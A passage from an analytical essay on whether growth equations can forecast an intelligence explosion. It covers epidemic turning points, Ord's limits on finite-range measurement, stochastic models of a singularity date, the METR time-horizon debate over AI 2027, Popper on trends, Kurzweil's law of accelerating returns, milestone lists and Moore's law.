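They added confinement to the standard epidemic model, in which uninfected people catch the disease from infected people, who later recover or die. In their version, uninfected people can enter confinement, where they are safe, and leave it because they have essential jobs or break the rules. The model fit official figures for 1 to 29 March 2020 well, but the parameter values compatible with the data gave opposite forecasts. In 26% of cases the lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak, and in the other 74% it only slowed the growth.

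At the median values from the fit, a small change in one rate separates continued growth from decline. Each day, 6.2% of exposed people enter confinement and 0.7% of confined people leave it, so about 10% of the uninfected population eventually remains exposed. This cuts new infections per active case from 0.425 a day to 0.043. Active cases end at a rate of only 0.021 a day, so the epidemic keeps growing, though its doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about 31. If 0.3% of confined people left each day instead of 0.7%, the number of cases would peak and fall. In both cases the curve bends downwards for weeks, so one can't tell from the bend alone which is under way.

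The peak came around 18 April. This is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 26% chance, especially since the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. It does show another limit of such forecasts, which is that they assume people and governments will carry on as before.

Even after the peak, it was hard to predict when the epidemic would end. Using data up to 9 May, the model predicted that active cases would fall below 1,000 around the end of October, with a spread of about three months.

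Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data from their own equations, using parameter values for which the epidemic never comes under control. When they fitted the model to the growth phase, they still got a wide range of possible outcomes, including a 3% chance of control. They concluded that better data would not be enough. This may be slightly too strong, because perfect data from a known equation should in principle identify its parameters. Some of the spread probably comes from their method, which allows for noise and uses an approximate solution. But real data are never perfect, so the practical lesson still holds. In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, the epidemiologist Samir Bhatt said that such unpredictability was not a new finding but was worth highlighting.

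Some turning-point forecasts succeed. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly gave 13 April as the turning point. This three-day lead is consistent with the short horizon for reliable prediction that Castro and colleagues found.

Knowledge from outside the case counts can let forecasts reach further ahead. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes there become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016.

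### Measurements over a finite range

An epidemic at least has a known upper limit, the size of the population. Divergence is harder to establish because it depends on what happens at arbitrarily high levels. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out divergence unless we make strong assumptions about the form of the growth relation.

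This follows from the integral test described earlier, which adds up the time a quantity takes to grow through every level. As long as growth is positive, passing through any measured range takes a finite time, so whether the total is finite depends only on the levels above that range.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = 0.01x², and we have measured this relation perfectly up to x = 1,000, which the quantity reaches after 99.9 years. These measurements would be the same whether or not the relation continues to hold afterward. If it does, the quantity becomes infinite at year 100. If the percentage growth rate instead stops rising at x = 1,000, the quantity grows exponentially from then on, by a factor of about 22,000 a year, and never becomes infinite.

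Weak returns don't rule out divergence either. Let dx/dt = √x, again starting from 1. After 198 years x has reached 10,000, and its growth rate has fallen from 100% a year to 1%. Anyone studying this record would conclude that growth was petering out. But if dx/dt follows x²/1,000,000 above 10,000, which matches √x at that point, x becomes infinite a hundred years later.

Assuming a power law removes the difficulty, because one exponent then applies at every level and measuring it at any level shows whether growth will diverge. But that conclusion depends on the assumption. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He recommends also looking at how the exponent changes as the level rises, and at how fast and how far generation times can fall.

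Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and the same progress is exponential on that measure. Divergence depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, though the logarithm may grow much more slowly before then.

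### A random model of the explosion date

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the date of divergence could be very uncertain even if we knew the growth relation at every level. Their preprint is theoretical, and they stress that its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

In one model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies capability A by 1 + h, where h is the size of the gain. The average wait for the next improvement is proportional to 1/A^ε, where ε is the growth exponent minus 1, so each improvement divides the next average wait by (1 + h)^ε. If ε is positive, the average waits shrink geometrically and have a finite sum, so capability is certain to reach infinity on some finite date, though the date depends on chance. If ε is zero or negative, capability never reaches infinity.

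The illustrations use an ε of 0.39, based on central estimates from a Cambridge working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, and an initial growth rate for capability equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, the ordinary equation without randomness diverges after 16.65 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average explosion date (months) | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance of explosion within a year |
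|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | about 1 in 8 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but not when it consists of a few large ones. If every improvement doubles capability, the wait for the first one accounts for about 42% of the variance in the date. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, or even what should count as one improvement.

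As the date approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the average time remaining, because after each improvement the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait shortened by the same factor. If each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average. When 19 months remain on average, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and when 1.9 months remain on average, it is about 1 to 3.2 months.

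This makes it hard to prepare for a particular date. Li and colleagues calculate that if a response takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their illustration the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even starting immediately would be too late to reach that probability.

This assumes that ε is known exactly. Uncertainty about ε matters more when ε could be close to zero, because the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published range for the returns ratio r, which is the returns to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The range runs from 0.727 to 2.094, and growth explodes only if r is above 1. Under their assumptions, there is a 74% chance that it is. If so, the median wait in the version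 without randomness is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of ε just above zero give such long delays.

A fixed delay prevents the explosion, as it did in the earlier equations. Here the delay is the time developers need to train and deploy a new system before an improvement can speed up research. Only finitely many improvements can arrive during each delay period, so capability is finite at every date.

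Growth can still be very fast. In the version without randomness, the logarithm of capability is eventually multiplied by r every delay period. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

### How much data reveals acceleration

Li and colleagues work out how much data an observer needs to tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth, which is easier than proving divergence. The observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives. The observer also knows the initial arrival rate and must decide whether the rate stays constant or rises by a known factor with each improvement.

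Let ℓ be the logarithm of that factor, so that ℓ = ε·log(1 + h). After k improvements the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the arrival rate, and the evidence from each wait is roughly proportional to the square of this difference. Adding these squares over n improvements gives a total that grows as ℓ²n³. The number of improvements needed is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). When ℓ is small, the formula is

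n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the acceptable error rate. For a 5% chance of error either way, z is 1.645.

Take ε = 0.39 and gains of 10% each:

- ℓ = 0.39 × log(1.1) = 0.0372
- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 3.19
- 0.0372^(−2/3) = 8.98
- n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 ≈ 29

The exact answer is 30. By then capability has risen about 17-fold and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start.

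| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time taken (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With small improvements, the observer can detect acceleration while most of the time remains. With large ones, the warning comes almost at the end.

A real observer would have a harder task. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest that the observer would need about 59% more improvements, though they haven't proved this. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is always enough, because a sufficiently slight acceleration would look like steady growth. Outsiders also have to rely on product releases and published papers, which are poor substitutes for a complete list of improvements.

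Even a successful test would show only that growth accelerated during the period observed. It could not show that the acceleration would continue, because that depends on the rule holding forever, which both hypotheses assume.

### The dispute over AI time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. These figures are compatible with either continuous acceleration or a single change from one exponential to a faster one.

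In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years. The forecast behind it extended METR's trend using both an ordinary exponential and a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that an AI able to do month-long tasks might need few new skills to do two-month ones.

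Each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that a curve of this form forces a near date. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, also found the arguments for it weak. We can see how strong the effect is by asking when the horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours.

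| Horizon at the start | Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 14 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Making the starting horizon 64 times shorter delays the exponential forecast by 27 months but the other forecast by only eight. So the near date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured level of AI ability.

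The forecasters replied that their model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it allowed others to criticise and improve it. Lifland released an updated version in June 2025. According to titotal, it dealt with some of the objections, but most still stood. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, describes setting the chance of super-exponential growth in the code to about zero because it looked suspect. The forecasters have since built a successor, the AI Futures Model.

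The objection shows that the forecast needs independent evidence for the shape of the curve. The curve may still be right, since doubling times may really be shrinking, and such a process would also be insensitive to its starting level.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge et al., 2026) fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's data and concluded that its turning point had already passed. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. If the turning point had passed by Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes in METR's January table, the ceiling could be no higher than about 640 minutes, or just under 11 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. A ceiling that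 low now looks very unlikely, but the later data cannot rule out a much higher one.

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and first doubles in about 4.5 months. The table gives horizons in hours for three possible curves.

| Months from now | Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 29 | 40 | 150 |
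| 36 | 72 | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 45 | 91 | 1,024 | infinite |

The curves differ greatly after three years, but METR's current tasks run only up to 16 hours of human work, and METR regards estimates above that as unreliable. The curves reach 16 hours after about 19, 18 and 15.5 months respectively, so telling them apart within the measurable range requires detecting differences of a few months at most. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, about as large as the gap between the exponential and the accelerating curve after a year.

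METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol do not help much, because METR says they are not robust. So the latest measurements show that horizons were still rising fast in early 2026, but cannot show which of these curves they are following. Testing models on longer tasks would help, though an infinite horizon would raise separate questions about what the measure means.

### Small errors in the equations

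Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that a forecast can fail even when the chosen equation is almost right. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting point grow, so forecasters run a model from many starting points and report probabilities. Frigg and colleagues showed that a small error in the equation itself can make those probabilities badly misleading.

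Their example is a population of fish. The forecaster uses the logistic map with a multiplier of 4:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The fish actually follow a slightly different rule:

next x = 4x(1 − x)·[0.98 + 0.08x(1 − x)]

In any single step, the two rules differ by at most 0.005. Starting both from 0.1 gives these values:

| Steps | Forecaster's model | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
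| 4 | 0.822 | 0.849 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.004 |

After eight steps, the model predicts a healthy population even though the fish have almost vanished, and knowing the starting point exactly would not have prevented this error.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that nobody has shown this behaviour to be generic among nonlinear models. The mathematical results on how models respond to altered equations concern qualitative long-run behaviour, and do not establish that small errors will usually ruin a forecast within a few steps. I think this is a fair limit on the example, which uses a map at the most chaotic end of its range, so each model has to be checked separately.

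These growth equations are not chaotic, and small errors have fairly little effect far from the threshold. In the version of Li and colleagues' model without randomness, overestimating ε by 0.02 when its true value is 0.39 moves the predicted date of the singularity by about 5%. But if the true value is zero, the same error makes the model predict a singularity where there is none. Omitting a small term can also make almost no difference for decades, until that term stops growth, as the damping term did in an earlier example. These errors matter most near the threshold or at high levels, where there are few data or none.

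### What evidence can settle

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by asking when capability will reach a given finite level. In the ordinary equation with ε = 0.39 and the starting growth rate used above, capability rises a hundredfold in about 14 months. With steady doubling every 4.5 months, the same rise takes about 30 months. Observers can check which forecast was better without deciding whether capability would eventually have become infinite.

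Estimates of returns are useful for such forecasts if they come with the range over which they apply. An exponent measured over a tenfold rise in capability is reasonable evidence about the next doubling but poor evidence about the next millionfold rise. Measuring the exponent separately at successive levels of capability is more informative than fitting one exponent to the whole record, because it can show whether returns are weakening.

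Evidence about mechanisms can sometimes rule out divergence when curve-fitting cannot. If chip fabrication, training or testing sets a minimum length for every round of feedback, growth cannot diverge, however well a singular curve fits the past. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. A lasting minimum in those times would be strong evidence against divergence, but falling times would not prove that it was coming.

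Forecasters can also test rival curves against new data if they write down their equations, parameters and expected errors in advance. They should compare growth rates as well as levels, because the failure of the 1960 population forecast was visible in growth rates about twenty years before it was visible in total population.

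## Laws of nature and historical trends

According to premise 4 of the argument for necessity, the relation between a quantity's level and the speed of its growth holds at every level and in every period. Measurements over a finite range cannot establish this, but a law of nature might. Astronomers can calculate a comet's path decades ahead because they trust the law of gravity in places where nobody has tested it. If self-reinforcing growth followed such a law, forecasters could trust a growth equation at levels no society has reached.

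### What makes a regularity a law

A law has to be general. "World population rose between 1800 and 1900" describes one planet in one century, so it can't be a law. "Every population with increasing returns grows ever faster" at least has the right form, because it covers any population that meets the condition.

A general statement can be true without being a law of nature. Philosophers often illustrate this with two statements, that no solid sphere of gold is a mile wide and that no solid sphere of uranium-235 is a mile wide. As far as anyone knows, both are true throughout the universe. The gold statement is an accident, true only because that much gold has never come together in one place. The uranium statement is true because a ball of about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 sustains a runaway chain reaction, so a mile-wide sphere would blow itself apart long before it was complete. Unlike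 the gold statement, it therefore supports a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would happen in a case that has not occurred. Here the claim is that anyone who tried to build the sphere would fail.

For thousands of years, the percentage growth rate of world population generally rose as population grew. A law would also have to hold in cases that never arose, such as a seventeenth century with cheap contraception. Kremer's model gives a reason to doubt that this pattern would, because in the model it depends on people using extra output to raise more children.

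Philosophers disagree about what separates laws from accidents. David Lewis thought laws are the regularities in whichever summary of all the facts best combines simplicity with information. David Armstrong thought a law is a real connection between properties that makes a regularity hold. For growth equations, James Woodward's approach in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is more useful. He asks how far a generalisation remains true when someone intervenes to change the quantities in it or the background conditions, and he allows the answer to be a matter of degree. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight permanently deforms it, and engineers rely on this relation even though it doesn't hold for every weight. A growth equation could have the same status. Premise 4 would then be false, but the equation would still be useful within its range.

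### Laws that hold "other things being equal"

Most generalisations outside physics need the qualification "other things being equal". People buy less bread when its price rises, for example, but they may buy more if their incomes rise at the same time. Philosophers call such generalisations ceteris paribus laws, after the Latin for this qualification.

The qualification may make the claim impossible to test. "Growth accelerates unless something prevents it" is compatible with every possible history, since anyone can say after a slowdown that something must have prevented acceleration. Premise 5, that nothing outside the relation stops it, is a qualification of this sort. Testing it requires listing in advance what would count as outside interference.

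In a pair of essays in *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Science* (2004), John Roberts argued that the social sciences have no laws, and Harold Kincaid argued that they do. Roberts's reason was that social-scientific generalisations have exceptions nobody can list in full, so a version qualified to allow for them either has no definite content or is trivially true. He still saw value in social science, because a regularity that holds for the most part, in a known range of societies, can explain and predict a good deal.

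Kincaid replied that physics is in much the same position. The law of gravity describes one force, but air also pushes on a falling leaf, so the leaf doesn't move as it would under gravity alone. Such interference doesn't disqualify the law of gravity, so it shouldn't disqualify the law of supply and demand either. Social scientists can also deal with interference by measuring it, showing that it is small, or finding cases where it is absent.

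Kincaid's defence seems right to me for single causes, but it doesn't support the argument that explosive growth is necessary. Perhaps more people always produce more ideas, other things being equal. That would make the feedback a law in his sense, but other causes could still counteract it, just as lift counteracts gravity on an aeroplane. Whether growth must diverge depends on the combined effect of all the causes, which a law about one cause doesn't settle.

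### Popper on trends and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that social science should predict the course of history by discovering laws of its development. He called this idea historicism, and two of his arguments are relevant to explosive growth.

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) distinguishes laws from trends. A law is a universal statement, whereas a statement about a trend describes the direction of change in a particular place and period. Explaining a trend requires both laws and initial conditions, and the trend will last only as long as those conditions do. Popper thought that historicists typically forgot the conditions and projected trends as if they were laws. He warned that a trend such as population growth might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate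 of world population peaked eleven years after the book came out.

Popper also pointed out that the evolution of life on Earth and human history are each a single process, and that a universal law cannot be tested on just one process. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar grow, however carefully, would have no reason to expect it to become a butterfly.

Some claims about history can be tested, because history contains many societies. Kremer, for example, compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another. Popper thought this kind of test was impossible for history as a whole, and his objection is much stronger against claims about world output or evolution in general, where there is only one case.

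Another objection to Popper's argument is that the conditions behind a trend can be known and can last. Astronomers project the planets' orbits far into the future, and these projections also depend on initial conditions, such as the absence of a passing star. Popper objected only to unconditional projection, and accepted that someone who knows the conditions behind a trend can predict what will happen while they persist. On his argument, anyone who projects continued acceleration has to say which conditions produced it and why they will continue, but the argument does not show that acceleration will stop.

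Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific means, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it. Popper supported this with a more formal argument that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

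We can predict the amount of knowledge without predicting its content. A publisher can forecast how many physics papers will appear next year without knowing their findings. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast ten more years of growth in the number of components on a chip without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Growth models make forecasts of this kind, so Popper's argument does not refute them.

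But to forecast amounts, we need a reason to expect discoveries to keep arriving at the same rate, and usually the only reason is that they have done so until now. That is a trend, so we again have to ask what conditions it depends on.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as meant to prove that the singularity is inevitable rather than just likely. Kurzweil (2004) offered it as "Kurzweil's Law" in *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?*, in answer to a question put to many thinkers. Kurzweil (2001) gives the fullest early version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years and claims that this doubling time is itself shrinking. The twenty-first century would then see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate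 of the year 2000.

The law starts from the claim that evolution builds on its own results. Cells made DNA possible, DNA made complex animals possible, one of these animals invented technology, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. This restates premise 1, which does not specify how strong the feedback is. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher Chollet accepts that scientists build on past results and that their number has grown exponentially, but argues that scientific progress is linear. He objects that supposed evidence of exponential progress, such as the number of patents, measures how many people work in a field and not how fast it advances. Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings, so both his claim and Kurzweil's need to specify a measure.

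Kurzweil next claims that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which adds a second level of exponential growth. Spending on computing has long grown this way, but its growth depends on demand and cannot outpace the economy indefinitely. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. The world economy was then about $47 trillion, so spending could double relative to the economy fewer than six times before computing absorbed all the world's output.

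Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues, however, that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, so that the successive S-curves form a continuing exponential. His main example is computing, which by 2001 had gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

This claim matters most for premise 4, and it has the weakest support. Four replacements in one industry are evidence that a fifth is likely, but they do not establish a mechanism that makes successors arrive on time. Solomonoff had only faith that more technologies would turn up. In other industries, successors have failed to appear. Airliners became several times faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, but today's cruise at about the same speed as the first successful jets. Kurzweil applies the law to "any true evolutionary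 process", so one could say that air travel has stopped being one, but that would make the law impossible to test.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits that reach a new habitat. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two relatively unbounded resources: its own growing order, since each stage supplies better tools for the next, and the variety of its environment, which supplies new options. He expects matter and energy to set limits within a couple of centuries, but not in this century. By his own account, then, the relation does not hold at every level, and he is defending a long trend that will eventually end.

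Others expect an earlier limit. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 for a "complexity brake" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They said that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more they find left to learn, so each further step in understanding takes more work. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. To Allen's remark that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, he replied that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from huge numbers of unpredictable events. The pressure of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

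A smooth total can come from chaotic parts, but the case for calling the result a law is stronger for gases than for chip-making. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, and they have tested it on many gases under conditions they chose. A thimbleful of air also contains more than 10^19 molecules that move almost independently. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a decision by one of them can change the total. These companies are also less independent than molecules, since they buy from the same suppliers and for decades worked to a shared plan.

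### How Kurzweil's equations produce a double exponential

The equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* use three quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge about how to build computers, and N is the resources that people devote to computation. In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

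V = c1·W and dW/dt = c2·V

Together these give dW/dt = c1c2·W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds resources, which multiply the effect of computing power, and assumes that they grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c2·N·V with N = c3·e^(c4·t)

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c1c2·N. Since N rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and W is doubly exponential. If g is the initial growth rate of knowledge, the solution is

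W = W0·exp[(g/c4)·(e^(c4·t) − 1)]

The acceleration comes entirely from the assumption about N, which the model does not explain. Suppose knowledge starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year. The table compares three assumptions about resources.

| Years elapsed | Resources constant | Resources grow 5% a year regardless | Resources grow as the square root of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4 |
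| 20 | 7.4 | 31 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | about 5 billion | – |

The middle column shows Kurzweil's model, but the right-hand column better matches his statement that people spend more on computing because it has become more effective. Sandberg objected that the model leaves out this feedback. Including it would produce a singularity, which Kurzweil rejects because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite. This is a sensible reason to distrust the right-hand column at year 20, but it doesn't justify preferring the middle column at year 10.

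The same appendix also reaches a double exponential from the logarithmic network effect described earlier, which needs no assumption about resources.

His other support is a curve fitted to the machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and ten and a half months today. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found that the calculations per second a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold gain over fifteen years, compared with more than 25,000-fold on Kurzweil's curve. Graphics processors have improved faster at the low-precision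 arithmetic that AI systems use, which narrows the gap but is unlikely to close it.

Kurzweil now seems to rely on a weaker claim. In an interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he based his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 on a price-performance trend that forms "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is an ordinary exponential rather than a double one. The Cato Institute's review of the book describes the law as a claim that information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper, which is also narrower than a claim about all evolution. Kurzweil had never expected infinity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past even though densities are finite.

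His forecast for 2029 may still come true, because steady exponential growth can reach any finite level. If it does, that would not show that growth rates must keep rising.

### Dating the singularity from milestones

Other evidence consists of lists of turning points, from the origin of life to the Internet, which seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals. In 2002, the physicist Theodore Modis compiled 28 of them from 13 sources. Kurzweil used the list in *The Singularity Is Near*, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from it.

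*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) uses the dates of milestones to estimate how much complexity each one added. It defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and it assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the time until the next. An exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve, which describes the rate of logistic growth, fit the resulting values about equally well except at the most recent point, but they lead to very different forecasts.

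| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis counted no new milestones in the period when the exponential curve predicted five, and concluded that the growth of complexity had peaked. But this conclusion depends on which events he counts as milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, a decade earlier than the logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one. His new fit puts the peak at about the present and the next milestone around 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than before.

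One new event could move the forecast so far because few of the points affect it. Modis notes that all the milestones before the Renaissance follow a purely exponential trend and barely affect the shape of the bell curve. The evidence for a peak therefore comes from about half a dozen events in the last six centuries. He chose some of the candidates himself and took 25 of the 128 from ChatGPT, after checking and editing them. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, by the blogger Culpepper (2015), objects that Modis also doesn't explain well what the ceiling consists of. A logistic curve for rabbits levels off because food runs out, but it isn't clear what runs out for complexity.

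Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed 27 of the milestones and argued that Kurzweil had misread his own graph. The pattern is not exponential but hyperbolic. If y is the number of milestones per year,

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation over billions of years. Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of Modis's sources and whose list shared only one event with his under the same name and date. The result was almost identical, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. The 1960 curve for world population has the same form and nearly the same singularity date. Korotayev had begun with serious doubts about both lists, but these results suggested to him that there was a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth.

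The fit has a simpler explanation. Suppose someone lists great events so that each is about half as old as the one before, say 4 billion years, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on. The gap after an event of age a is a/2, so the rate of events at that point is 2/a. This is Korotayev's equation, with a constant of 2 and a singularity at the date from which the compiler measures the ages. Both lists roughly follow this pattern, and each covers such a wide range of ages that even large errors hardly affect the fit.

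People tend to make lists like this whether or not history has accelerated smoothly. As Sandberg points out, we have more information about recent times, and recent events seem more dramatic. The musician and computer scientist Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends have any predictive value or merely connect arbitrarily chosen points. A historian writing in 1800 with the same bias towards recent events would probably have found a singularity early in the nineteenth century. Modis and Panov could share this bias even if they used no common sources, so their agreement does not remove the doubt.

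Korotayev does not expect a singularity. He reads the singularity date as the sign of an inflexion point, and thinks the slowdown has already begun, as it did for world population. His reading is plausible, but it is based on the comparison with population, not on the equation. Taken literally, the equation gives four or five new milestones between 2000 and 2026.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is probably the strongest candidate for a law among technological trends. Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. The industry kept roughly to this pace for decades, as the number of components on a chip grew more than a millionfold.

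Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", a description that Kurzweil quotes and rejects. Isaac had a good case, because the forecast helped to coordinate the work that made it true. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry had to achieve, and by when, for transistor density to keep doubling. A maker of lenses or chemicals would lose its customers if it fell behind and have nobody to sell to if it got too far ahead.

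Moore's law also became much harder to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year only because the research effort grew as well.

This is a rough test of Kurzweil's second equation, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to resources. If research effort is the relevant resource, an 18-fold increase should have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Instead, it stayed at about two years. The test isn't exact, because Kurzweil's N covers all spending on computation, not only research, but the discrepancy is very large. The increase in research effort also shows that Moore's law fails on counterfactuals, because density would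 have grown far more slowly if companies had kept their research budgets at the 1971 level.

*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, reports that Moore said in 2005 that the trend could not last indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials". The semiconductor industry's last international roadmap appeared in 2016. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said in 2023 that the doubling time was now closer to three years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and gives their density as about 15% higher than that of a process it introduced some two years earlier, compared with the 100% gain expected at the old pace.

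Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that manufacturers would turn to building upwards. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers and join several chips in one package, and the computing power available to AI developers has continued to grow rapidly. But much of that growth comes from spending more on chips rather than getting more computing power per dollar.

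### Forecasts that change what they forecast

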